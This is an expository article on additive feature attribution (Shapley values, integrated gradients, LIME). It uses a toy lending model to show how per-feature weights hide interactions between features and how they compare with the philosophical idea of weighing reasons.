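# Additive feature attribution as a model of how neural networks weigh considerations

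## What does it mean to explain a model's decision by weighted factors?

Feature attribution techniques explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model, such as a patient's risk score or the label on a photograph. They give each part of the input a positive or negative number for its contribution to the output, and these numbers plus a starting value add up to the output. Developers use the numbers to find faults in a model, and a product can show them to a doctor or a customer as the rationale for a recommendation. The numbers resemble the weights a person might give to the points for and against a choice. Whether they can be interpreted that way depends partly on how the model combines its inputs and partly on what it means for a reason to have a weight.

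### Scores, thresholds and baselines

Attribution methods treat a model as a function that takes in features and outputs a score. A *feature* is any part of the input that a method can score separately, such as a column in a table, a word in a document, or a patch of an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and assumes nothing about what is inside the function, so the model can be a deep network or a collection of decision trees. Someone has to set a threshold to turn the score into a decision, but the usual attributions divide up the score and ignore the threshold.

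A toy lending model makes this concrete. It has three features, each of which takes the value 1 or 0. I is 1 if the applicant states a good income, V is 1 if the lender has verified that income, and D is 1 if the applicant has recently defaulted on a debt. The score is

f = 4·I·V − 2·D

and the lender approves the loan if the score is above 0. An applicant with all three features scores 4 − 2 = 2 and gets the loan. In a real network nobody can read off a formula like this one. Here anyone can, which makes it possible to hold an explanation up against the thing it explains.

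To credit the income with part of the 2, a method needs something to compare the income with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore define an attribution relative to a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. They justify this by noting that people assign blame in the same way, implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects. For the loan, the obvious choice is an application with I, V and D all at 0, which scores 0. The *attribution* of a feature is then its share of the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, which here is 2.

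The choice of baseline can change the shares a lot. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with no default and a good stated income that the lender has not checked. This baseline also scores 0, but the income is now the same on both sides, so its share is 0 and verification gets the full 4. Sarpong and Commey consider a similar model, which multiplies two features, and conclude that both answers are valid because they come from different comparisons. From here on, the baseline is the blank application.

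Relative to this baseline, the usual methods report I +2, V +2 and D −2. Two of the best-known methods reach these figures differently. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the orders in which the features can change from baseline to applicant, while integrated gradients accumulate the model's rate of change along the straight line between the two. Readers naturally take the figures as two reasons for the loan and one against, with the balance in favour. The literature has encouraged this reading from early on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that diagnoses flu. The explanation marks sneezing and headache as contributing to the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The paper describes this as "a small list of symptoms with relative weights", which a doctor can use to judge whether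 to trust the prediction.

Such lists can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader can see from this that the classifier will do badly on text from other sources, without needing a theory of reasons.

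### Additive models and additive explanations

Removing the good income from the successful loan application lowers the score from 2 to −2, a drop of 4, although the report attributes only 2 to income. Removing verification instead also lowers the score by 4. Adding either one alone to the blank application leaves the score unchanged, because 4·1·0 and 4·0·1 are both 0. The +2 for income is therefore halfway between the 0 that income adds by itself and the 4 that the applicant would lose without it.

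A function is *additive* if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature only. The word applies both to models and to explanations of models, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a second, simpler model. In an *additive feature attribution method*, their term, this second model has the form

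g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where each z is 1 or 0 according to whether a feature is present, each φ is the attribution of that feature, and φ₀ is the starting value. The explanation is additive by definition, whatever the model may be. For the loan it comes to 2·I + 2·V − 2·D, and it can be set beside the model for every possible applicant:

| I | V | D | Model's score | Loan? | Total of the attributions |
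|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | no | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | 2 |

The two sets of scores agree wherever income and verification are both present or both missing, and they disagree everywhere else. The method allows this because Lundberg and Lee require a match only for the input being explained, here the bottom row, where the scores are equal. But the last column also gives the scores of a different lender whose model really is 2·I + 2·V − 2·D, and that model would receive the same attributions for the same applicant. This second lender would approve someone with a good unverified income and no default, while the first would turn that person down.

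What separates the two models is an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the separate effects. For two features it is a second-order difference: the score with both, minus the score with only the one, minus the score with only the other, plus the score with neither. For I and V, holding the default in place, that is

2 − (−2) − (−2) + (−2) = 4.

Without the default, the sum is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0, again 4. For I and D, with the income verified, the sum is 2 − 4 − (−2) + 0 = 0. So the default enters the model additively, while income and verification have an effect only together.

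Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, offers some evidence that features with near-equal scores often behave differently in models fitted to ordinary data, not only in contrived formulas. Oh takes the same second-order difference between one feature and all the rest together, which compares what the feature does in context with what it does alone. On that basis Oh labels a feature as standing alone, or as amplified, made redundant, switched off or reversed by the other features. The test used random forests (models that average many decision trees) fitted to data on insurance charges, wine, house prices and bicycle hire. Among pairs of features whose Shapley-based scores had the same sign and lay within 10% of each other, between 45 and 57% received different labels. The exact percentages deserve caution, because Oh kept only the clear cases, 812 of 3,360 entries,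 and the labels depend on thresholds that the analyst picks. The models were also tree models, not neural networks. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point that individual Shapley values give no way to assess synergy or redundancy between features.

### Reasons, defeaters and conditions

A fact can bear on a decision in more ways than by counting for or against an option. Here, a *consideration* is a fact that bears on a decision in any way. A *pro tanto reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an option and that other reasons can outweigh. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. One reason *outweighs* another when they favour incompatible options and it matters more,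 as when Sarah's promise to visit her mother matters more than the rest she would get at home. *Defeat* includes outweighing, but also cases where a consideration stops another from counting without itself counting the other way. An *enabling condition* is a fact that must hold for some other consideration to count, but is not itself a reason.

The example of Sarah comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, which also describes a fact that matters without having any weight itself. If someone extracts a promise by coercion, the coercion may be no reason to do anything, yet it bears on what to do because it prevents the promise from being a reason.

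Verification in the loan model seems to be a fact of this indirect sort. A loan officer would say that the applicant's income is the reason to lend and that checking it allows it to count. She would be unlikely to list the check as a second, equal point in the applicant's favour. The attribution nevertheless gives the two facts the same sign and size.

The list of signed numbers can be called a *weighted-sum explanation*, which accounts for a decision as the total of separately weighted factors. Lenders and officials often give a shorter *single-factor explanation*, which names one factor as the reason, such as "refused because of the default". Suppose a second applicant has a recent default and a good stated income that the lender never verified. The score is −2, with attributions of 0 for income, 0 for verification and −2 for the default. Naming the default as the reason is less secure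 than it seems, because without it the applicant would score 0 and the lender would still refuse, since approval requires a score above 0.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that a short, highly idealised explanation can still allow people to assess whether a decision was justified, provided that it lets them predict what the system will do. When a council bans tall buildings, people can assess the decision from the two or three considerations that mattered to the majority, without scans of the members' brains. In Zerilli's clearest machine example, a single factor is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues found that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and since snow is not a property of wolves, the classification can be dismissed as unjustified. Zerilli grants that the approach works less well when many features contribute about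 equally, because a short list may not let people predict the system's decisions well and a full one would be too long to follow.

### Three claims in one reading

Someone who reads +2, +2 and −2 as reasons weighed against each other accepts three claims, but could accept any one of them while doubting the others.

One assumption behind explaining a decision by weighted factors is that each factor has its own weight. In the loan example, income would have to count by some amount apart from its combination with any other feature. The default does have such a weight in the formula, −2. The 4 belongs to income and another feature jointly. A method can split it evenly between them, which is a reasonable convention when neither feature is worth anything alone, but the model doesn't contain two separate weights of 2.

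A further claim is that the weights are independent of one another, so that the income would count for the same amount whatever else were true of the applicant. The features themselves may still be correlated, since good incomes may go with fewer defaults across a population without either changing what the other counts for. The loan officer rejects independence but still gives each factor its own weight. On her account, the successful applicant's income counts for 4, verification for nothing and the default for −2, but the income would have counted for nothing if the check had failed. Her weights add up to the correct score of 2, but so do 2, 2 and −2, so we cannot tell from the total which set is right.

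The final claim is that the weights add. Imagine a lender who always gives a good income a weight of 4 and large savings a weight of 3, but judges applicants only by the strongest point in their favour. An applicant with both has 4 on her side, not 7, so the weights don't add even though each is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weighing separates the corresponding questions: how context settles the weight of a single reason, how several reasons for one option combine, and how the totals for rival options compete. Philosophers dispute whether reasons ever combine by simple addition. That dispute can't arise for feature attributions, because methods like Shapley values and integrated gradients are defined so that the attributions total the difference from the baseline, whether the model adds its inputs or multiplies them.

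## How do Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME compute the weights?

Shapley values, integrated gradients and the simplest version of LIME all divide the 4 points for income and verification evenly. But they use different calculations, and small changes to the model or the settings are enough to make them give different weights.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together, given what each group of them could earn. In feature attribution the features are the players, and a *value function*, v, gives the model's output when only a chosen set of features counts as present. For the loan, the simplest value function keeps the applicant's values for the features in the set and takes the rest from the blank application. So v({I, D}) is −2, the score of someone with a good but unverified income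 and a default.

Now start from the blank application and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. The change in the score when a feature switches is its *marginal contribution*, and it can depend on which features have switched already. Three features can switch in six orders:

| Order | Income (I) | Verification (V) | Default (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, V, D | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| I, D, V | 0 | 4 | −2 |
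| V, I, D | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| V, D, I | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| D, I, V | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| D, V, I | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Whichever of income and verification comes later collects the full 4, and each comes later in three of the six orders. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of features that come before i.

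Shapley values can also be calculated in a second way, which Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend to newcomers as more intuitive. This method starts with the amount each set of features contributes jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. Game theorists call this amount the set's *Harsanyi dividend*. The loan has only two nonzero dividends, 4 for income and verification together and −2 for the default alone. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the features in its set and adds up each feature's shares.

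Shapley justified the rule by proving that it is the only one that meets certain requirements. Most of the machine-learning literature uses four. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the total. *Symmetry* gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every group. The *dummy* requirement gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group. *Additivity* requires that when two games are combined by summing their payoffs, each player's shares are summed too. Additivity in this sense concerns sums of whole games, so players within a game can still interact in any way. Shapley himself used three axioms, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. The first covers both efficiency and dummies by giving the entire payoff to any group of players that determines the payoff on its own.

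The loan example shows how the axioms determine the weights. The game is the sum of two simpler games, one worth 4 when income and verification are both present and the other worth −2 when the default is present. In the first game, the default is a dummy and gets 0. Income and verification are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 2 each. In the second game, the default gets the whole −2, and additivity lets us sum the results. The general proof works the same way because every game is a weighted sum of games that have a nonzero value only when every player in a particular set is present.

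Someone who rejects one of the axioms can divide the total differently. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Frye and others to give up symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A lender might similarly insist that an applicant has to state an income before anyone can check it. That leaves the three orders with I ahead of V, so verification gets 4 and income 0, even though the model is the same. The even split comes from treating the two features as interchangeable, which they are in the formula but not in the loan officer's account of her reasons.

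### What it means for a feature to be absent

Lundberg and Lee applied Shapley's result to model explanations under the name SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, already had the additive form g, and that within this form only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. *Local accuracy* requires g to match the model's output at the input being explained. *Missingness* requires features that the input lacks to get an attribution of 0. *Consistency* requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not decrease. The proof adapts Young's 1985 theorem about games.

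The theorem takes the value function as given, but for most models there is no obvious way to choose one, because a network trained on three inputs can't run on two. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, E[f(z) | z_S]. For the loan, this would be the average score of all past applicants who match this one on the features in S. This is called the *conditional* value function. It is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee usually approximate it by treating the features as independent. They keep the known features fixed and draw the others from the data, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. This gives the *marginal*, or interventional, value function. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of the method, is therefore defined with the conditional value function but computed with the marginal one.

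The difference can be large when features are correlated. Suppose the lender's records have another column, C, for whether a debt collector has contacted the applicant. The model ignores C, but in the data C is 1 exactly when D is 1, and half of past applicants have defaulted. The −2·D term of the score then averages −1 over past applicants. For someone with a default it is −2, so the attributions to C and D for this term must sum to −1. With the marginal value function, C gets 0 because changing it doesn't affect the score, and D gets −1. With the conditional value function, learning only that C is 1 lowers the term's expected value from −1 to −2, as learning that D is 1 would, so each column gets −½.

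Kumar and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether crediting a column like C is a merit. It can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive attribute, but critics find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions "a catch-22". The conditional version requires the analyst to model how all the features relate to each other, and its result depends on which features the analyst lists. In the example, the default's share halves once C is on the list, although every applicant's score stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi found in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that sparse data cause further trouble. If only one past applicant has exactly this income, conditioning on income leaves a single record to average over.

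The marginal version has the opposite weakness of running the model on inputs that never occur. In the loan example, three of the six orders switch verification on before income, which produces an application where the lender has verified a good income that the applicant never stated. The toy formula correctly gives 4·0·1 = 0 for the income part, but a trained network would have to extrapolate, and the extrapolated output would go into the attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

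The marginal function seems better for measuring how a model weighs its inputs, because it gives no weight to a column that the model ignores. But the weights it produces are only as reliable as the model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

Shapley values take a lot of computation with either function. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) counts d·2^(d−1) separate marginal contributions for d features, which is more than ten million for 20 features. Fast exact algorithms exist for special cases such as tree models. Otherwise, programs estimate the average from a sample.

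### Integrated gradients

Instead of switching features one at a time, integrated gradients move all of them together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with feature i alone. The method needs a model that gives scores, and rates of change, for inputs in between. Neural networks generally do, but decision trees don't, because their output moves in jumps.

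For the loan, I, V and D all equal α along the line. The rate of change with respect to income is 4·V, or 4α, which integrates to 2 between 0 and 1, so income's attribution is 2. Verification gets 2 by the same calculation. The rate for the default is −2 everywhere, so its attribution is −2. The three attributions sum to 2, the difference between the model's output for the loan and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness* and derive it from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values.

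A simpler method would multiply each feature's change by the rate at the applicant's own position. That gives 4, 4 and −2, which add up to 6, three times the score. Rates at a single point can also miss a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the rate of change is 0, even though x alone raised the output. Integrated gradients credits x with the increase because it includes the rates along the line from the baseline.

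Integrated gradients also take much less computation than averaging over orders. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough, whereas the pixels of a 100-by-100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways.

Many other routes lead from baseline to input, and each gives a complete set of attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line as the only single route that always treats symmetric features alike. The original uniqueness claims have not fully held up. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that two later papers give counterexamples and offer four replacement characterizations, each of which uniquely identifies integrated gradients within a stated class of methods. One uses linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and a condition they call symmetric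 monotonicity.

### When the two methods agree

The eight combinations of I, V and D are the corners of a cube, and each of the six orders is a route along its edges from the blank application to the applicant. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over those six routes, while integrated gradients use the straight diagonal between the same two corners. It is not obvious that the two methods should give the same numbers.

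That they do for the loan follows from a theorem of Guillermo Owen's from 1972. Owen extended the value function from the corners to the whole cube. His *multilinear extension*, F, matches v at every corner and changes at a constant rate when only one coordinate moves. *DU-Shapley* (2023) cites the result as Theorem 5 of his paper:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (t, …, t) dt

This is the formula for integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros to an input of ones, with F in place of the model. The score 4·I·V − 2·D is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, so it is its own multilinear extension, and both methods integrate the same partial derivatives along the same diagonal.

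Probability makes this easier to understand. If each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, the features arrive in a random order. When income arrives at time t, verification is already present with probability t. Income adds 4 if verification is present and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is 4t, the same as the rate of change on the diagonal. Averaging over t gives 2.

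Shapley values and integrated gradients no longer agree once the model is nonlinear in a single feature. Take f = x₁²·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Neither feature raises the output without the other, so Shapley's rule gives ½ to each. Integrated gradients follow the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ = x₂ = α. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2·x₁·x₂ = 2α², which integrates to ⅔, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁² = α², which integrates to ⅓. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that integrated gradients always divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, the first feature gets 100/101 of the total, which the paper describes as much more equitable than Shapley's equal split.

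This is reasonable if x₁ varies continuously, as an amount of money does, but harder to defend for yes-or-no features. Replacing the original lender's formula with 4·I²·V − 2·D would leave every possible applicant's score unchanged, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. Shapley values with the blank baseline would also stay the same. Integrated gradients, however, would give income 8/3 and verification 4/3. The difference comes entirely from how the formula treats values of I between 0 and 1, which no applicant has.

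Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. The output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients give it the whole output of 1, while Shapley values give each feature ½. They concede that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

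### LIME

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. For a text, the program deletes random words; for an image, it greys out random patches. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the explanation g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. In the usual version g is a weighted sum of at most K features, and its coefficients are the attributions. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, while one by the Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

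The interaction in the loan model is small enough to fit by hand. The term 4·I·V equals 4 when both features are 1 and 0 at the other three corners. Leave out the penalty and count all four corners equally. The best coefficient for income is then the average score with income minus the average without it, (4 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 2, and verification also gets 2. The average over all corners is 1, so the constant has to be −1:

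g = 2·I + 2·V − 1

The slopes match the Shapley values, but the fit is off by 1 at every corner. For the applicant being explained, it gives 3 where the model gives 4, so it fails local accuracy. Adding the default contributes exactly −2·D because that part of the score is already linear.

LIME doesn't normally count all corners equally. Suppose that each feature missing from a copy multiplies the copy's weight by some number q between 0 and 1. The exponential weighting of Ribeiro and colleagues does this when used with ordinary straight-line distance, where q = exp(−1/σ²) and σ is a width that the user sets. The weighted fit for 4·I·V then gives income and verification a coefficient of 4/(1 + q) each. This coefficient is 2 when q is 1 and about 2.67 when q is ½. As q approaches 0, it approaches 4, the amount the applicant would lose without the feature. So changing the width alone can move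 the reported weight of income anywhere between its Shapley value and that full loss.

Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weighting as a rule of thumb and derive one that produces Shapley values. It puts infinite weight on the copy with every feature present and the copy with none, so the fit must be exact for both. For 4·I·V, the constant is then 0 and the coefficients must sum to 4. The two remaining copies carry equal weight, so each coefficient is 2. KernelSHAP runs this regression, usually on a sample of the copies.

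Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and presenting that figure with the explanation. The choice of features also limits LIME. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express.

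### Five choices behind the numbers

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference (their word for the baseline), the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME uses and how heavily each one is weighted. Conservation rules apply to methods that work backwards through a network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back from layer to layer until it reaches the inputs, keeping the total the same. DeepLIFT similarly passes back the difference between the output and a reference output.

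Their verdict on DeepLIFT and relevance propagation needs correcting. One of their tables lists both methods as giving the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function, at least under standard rules, though another table lists this as conditional. Sundararajan and colleagues deny that the methods have this property, because both replace rates of change with finite differences. The chain rule of calculus fails in general for finite differences, so the attributions can depend on how a network is wired. Two training runs that ended in the same function could therefore yield different explanations of the same decision.

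Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that includes reporting all of these choices. This is sound advice, but they go too far in concluding that when two methods with different choices disagree, the disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. Shapley values and integrated gradients follow different paths, yet with the same single baseline they must agree whenever the score changes at a constant rate as each feature is varied alone. If they disagree by more than numerical error, that rate must vary for at least one feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. The two lenders with I and I² in their formulas differ in this way, and comparing the two methods would reveal the difference even though no applicant's score does.

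## Do these methods assume that the model adds up independent contributions?

None of these methods assumes that the model adds up independent contributions, and all of them can run on a model that multiplies its inputs or picks the largest one. However, each method returns one number per feature, which can only express a sum, so a reader can't tell from the numbers whether the model itself is additive.

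Shapley's theorem does not assume that a group of features is worth the sum of what its members are worth. It applies to every game, including games in which players achieve nothing alone. People make the additive assumption when they use the attributions to work out what a smaller group of features would have scored. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025), by contrast, holds that Shapley's framework itself implicitly assumes an additive structure.

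### Four meanings of "additive"

Neither the efficiency requirement nor the additivity axiom restricts how a model combines its features. Efficiency constrains the total of the attributions, and additivity applies to sums of whole models.

"Additive" can describe an explanation, such as Lundberg and Lee's g, or the model itself. An additive model can have nonlinear terms, as in x₁² + log x₂.

| Property | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | LIME |
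|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions total the change from the baseline | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Attributions for two added models are the sums of the separate attributions | Yes | Yes | Yes for a plain weighted fit, not if each model gets its own selection of features |
| Explanation is an additive function | Yes, with the attributions as coefficients of g | Yes, with the attributions as coefficients of g | Yes, by construction |
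| Method requires an additive model | No | No | No |

Some shortcuts for calculating Shapley values assume that the model is linear, even though the definition doesn't. Lundberg and Lee list two optional assumptions that simplify the expected values in SHAP. One is feature independence, which leads to the marginal value function. The other is model linearity, which allows a program to run the model once on the average values of the missing features, instead of running it many times and averaging the outputs. The results can differ if the model isn't linear. For example, if a model computes x² and x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average output is 2, but the output for the average x is 1. According to Lundberg and Lee, DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values under both assumptions if its reference input is the average input.

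Even when a model is additive, correlation between features can change the attributions that the conditional value function gives. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of x₁ + 3x₂, where both features average 0 and have correlation α. For the input (1, 1), the conditional value function gives attributions of 1 + α and 3 − α. When α is close to 1, each feature gets about 2, even though one coefficient is three times the other. The marginal value function gives 1 and 3 whatever the correlation.

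Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a general version of this contrast. With the marginal value function, Shapley values recover every term of an additive model exactly, however strongly the features depend on each other. With the conditional function, the guarantee holds only if the features are independent. They also checked this on an additive model of travel data. For the feature they plotted, the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, which was far from straight. So Shapley values can faithfully explain a model whose features have complicated effects, provided that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features.

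### Sums and products

In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues compare what Shapley values report for a linear model and for a product. If the model is β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d·x_d and the features are independent, the attribution of feature i is

βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

where E[Xᵢ] is the feature's average. Suppose that half of past applicants have defaulted. An applicant with a default then gets −2·(1 − ½) = −1 for it. The coefficient is visible in the answer, but the answer isn't the coefficient. An applicant with exactly average income would get 0 for income from a linear model that relied on income more than anything else. Even in the most favourable case, an attribution is a weight multiplied by a distance from the average.

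For a product x₁·x₂·…·x_d of independent features that all average 0, Shapley's rule gives every feature f(x)/d. Any missing feature contributes its average, 0, which makes the product 0, so only the complete set can have a nonzero value. The rule divides that value equally among the features. With inputs of 10 and 2, the product is 20 and each feature gets 10, although one input is five times the other.

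This result depends on the zero averages as well as on the multiplication. If both features average 1, the attributions for the same input are ½·(10 − 1)·(2 + 1) = 13.5 and ½·(2 − 1)·(10 + 1) = 5.5. They add up to 19, which is the product, 20, minus the average product, now 1. The larger input now gets the larger share, but neither attribution depends on its feature alone, since each formula contains the other feature's value.

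Kumar and colleagues trace part of the problem to the additivity axiom. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the dummy requirement. Without it, a method could give nothing to the dummies and divide the total equally among the other features. In the loan example, this rule would give ⅔ each to income, verification and the default, even though the default lowers the score. Shapley values therefore need the additivity axiom to describe additive models sensibly. Kumar and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to learn which changes would move the prediction most, Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as the equal split is about linear ones.

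The axiom is easier to defend for models than for games. Adding two unrelated games may mean little, but a random forest averages its trees, and it would be odd if the explanation of the forest were not the average of the explanations of the trees. Young's theorem, which Lundberg and Lee adapted, derives Shapley values from a consistency condition instead of the axiom. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis that corrects parts of their proofs, confirms that the values are unique under local accuracy, missingness, restricted consistency and a restricted form of symmetry. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant. Deriving the values this way does not change them, so they still leave out the same information about interactions.

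### AND, OR and XOR

To see what the numbers leave out, it helps to calculate the Harsanyi dividends, the amounts that sets of features create jointly. The dividend of a set S is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. For one feature, this is its effect alone, v({i}) − v(∅). For two features it is the second-order difference that measured the interaction between income and verification. For larger sets, the alternating signs remove everything that the smaller sets already account for. Shapley's equal split then gives feature i the sum of d(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i.

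Three hypothetical checks use a payslip and a tax return. One lender requires both documents (AND), and another accepts either one (OR). The third check is a fraud alarm that goes off if only one document shows a job (XOR, or "exclusive or"). In each case, the applicant has both documents and the baseline applicant has neither.

| Check | Neither | Payslip only | Return only | Both | Dividends: payslip, return, pair | Attributions: payslip, return |
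|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | ½, ½ |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Under AND, the documents have value only as a pair, so each gets half. Under OR, each document is worth 1 alone, but the pair is worth 1 less than the sum, so ½ is subtracted from each. An applicant who reads "½, ½" can't tell whether she would still have got the loan without the payslip. For the alarm, each document's half of the −2 cancels its separate effect, so the attributions are the same as for an alarm that ignores both documents.

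A better way of averaging wouldn't fix this, because the two documents play identical roles in each check, and any method that treats them alike and divides the total between them must give these answers. LIME can distinguish the three checks because it doesn't have to divide the total. If each missing document halves a copy's weight in the fit, each document's coefficient is about 0.67 for AND, 0.33 for OR and −0.33 for XOR. The coefficients differ because the fit gives the most weight to copies close to the applicant, where removing one document loses the AND loan, doesn't affect the OR loan and sets off the XOR alarm. But LIME still fits a sum that has no term for the two documents together.

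The cancellation matters in practice if the feature is sensitive. Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe an invented admissions rule, f = g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. The rule admits anyone with a score above 0. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both variables average 0, her attributions for gender and department are both 0. Knowing only her gender would raise the expected score from 0 to 1, and so would knowing only her department, but knowing both returns it to 0, as in the alarm example.

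The amount of missing information grows quickly with the number of features. Once the baseline is fixed, n features have 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, one for every nonempty set, and the explanation reduces them to n numbers. That is 3 numbers for 7 dividends in the loan example, and 20 for 1,048,575 with twenty features. Many of the dividends may be 0 in a particular model, but you can't tell which from the attributions. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. In an example from *Shapley Residuals*, the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both give each feature an attribution of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) when the features are independent and average 0.

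### The closest sum and its errors

Although the attributions lose information, the regression behind KernelSHAP shows that they are the best additive summary in a precise sense. Enouen and Liu credit Charnes and others with showing in 1988 that the Shapley values minimise

Σ w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²

where the inner sum runs over the features in S and the outer sum over every set except the empty and the complete one. The φs must add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the complete set. A set of s features has weight w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s)·s·(n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size.

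With three features, all six intermediate sets have a weight of ⅓. Write a, b and c for the attributions of income, verification and the default. The total squared error for the loan, leaving out the common factor of ⅓, comes to

a² + (a − 4)² + b² + (b − 4)² + 2(c + 2)²

if a, b and c add up to 2. The minimum is at a = 2, b = 2 and c = −2, the usual attributions. But the error there is still 16, because the sum is 2 points too high for each of the four applicants who have income or verification without the other. No other choice of three numbers with the right total does better.

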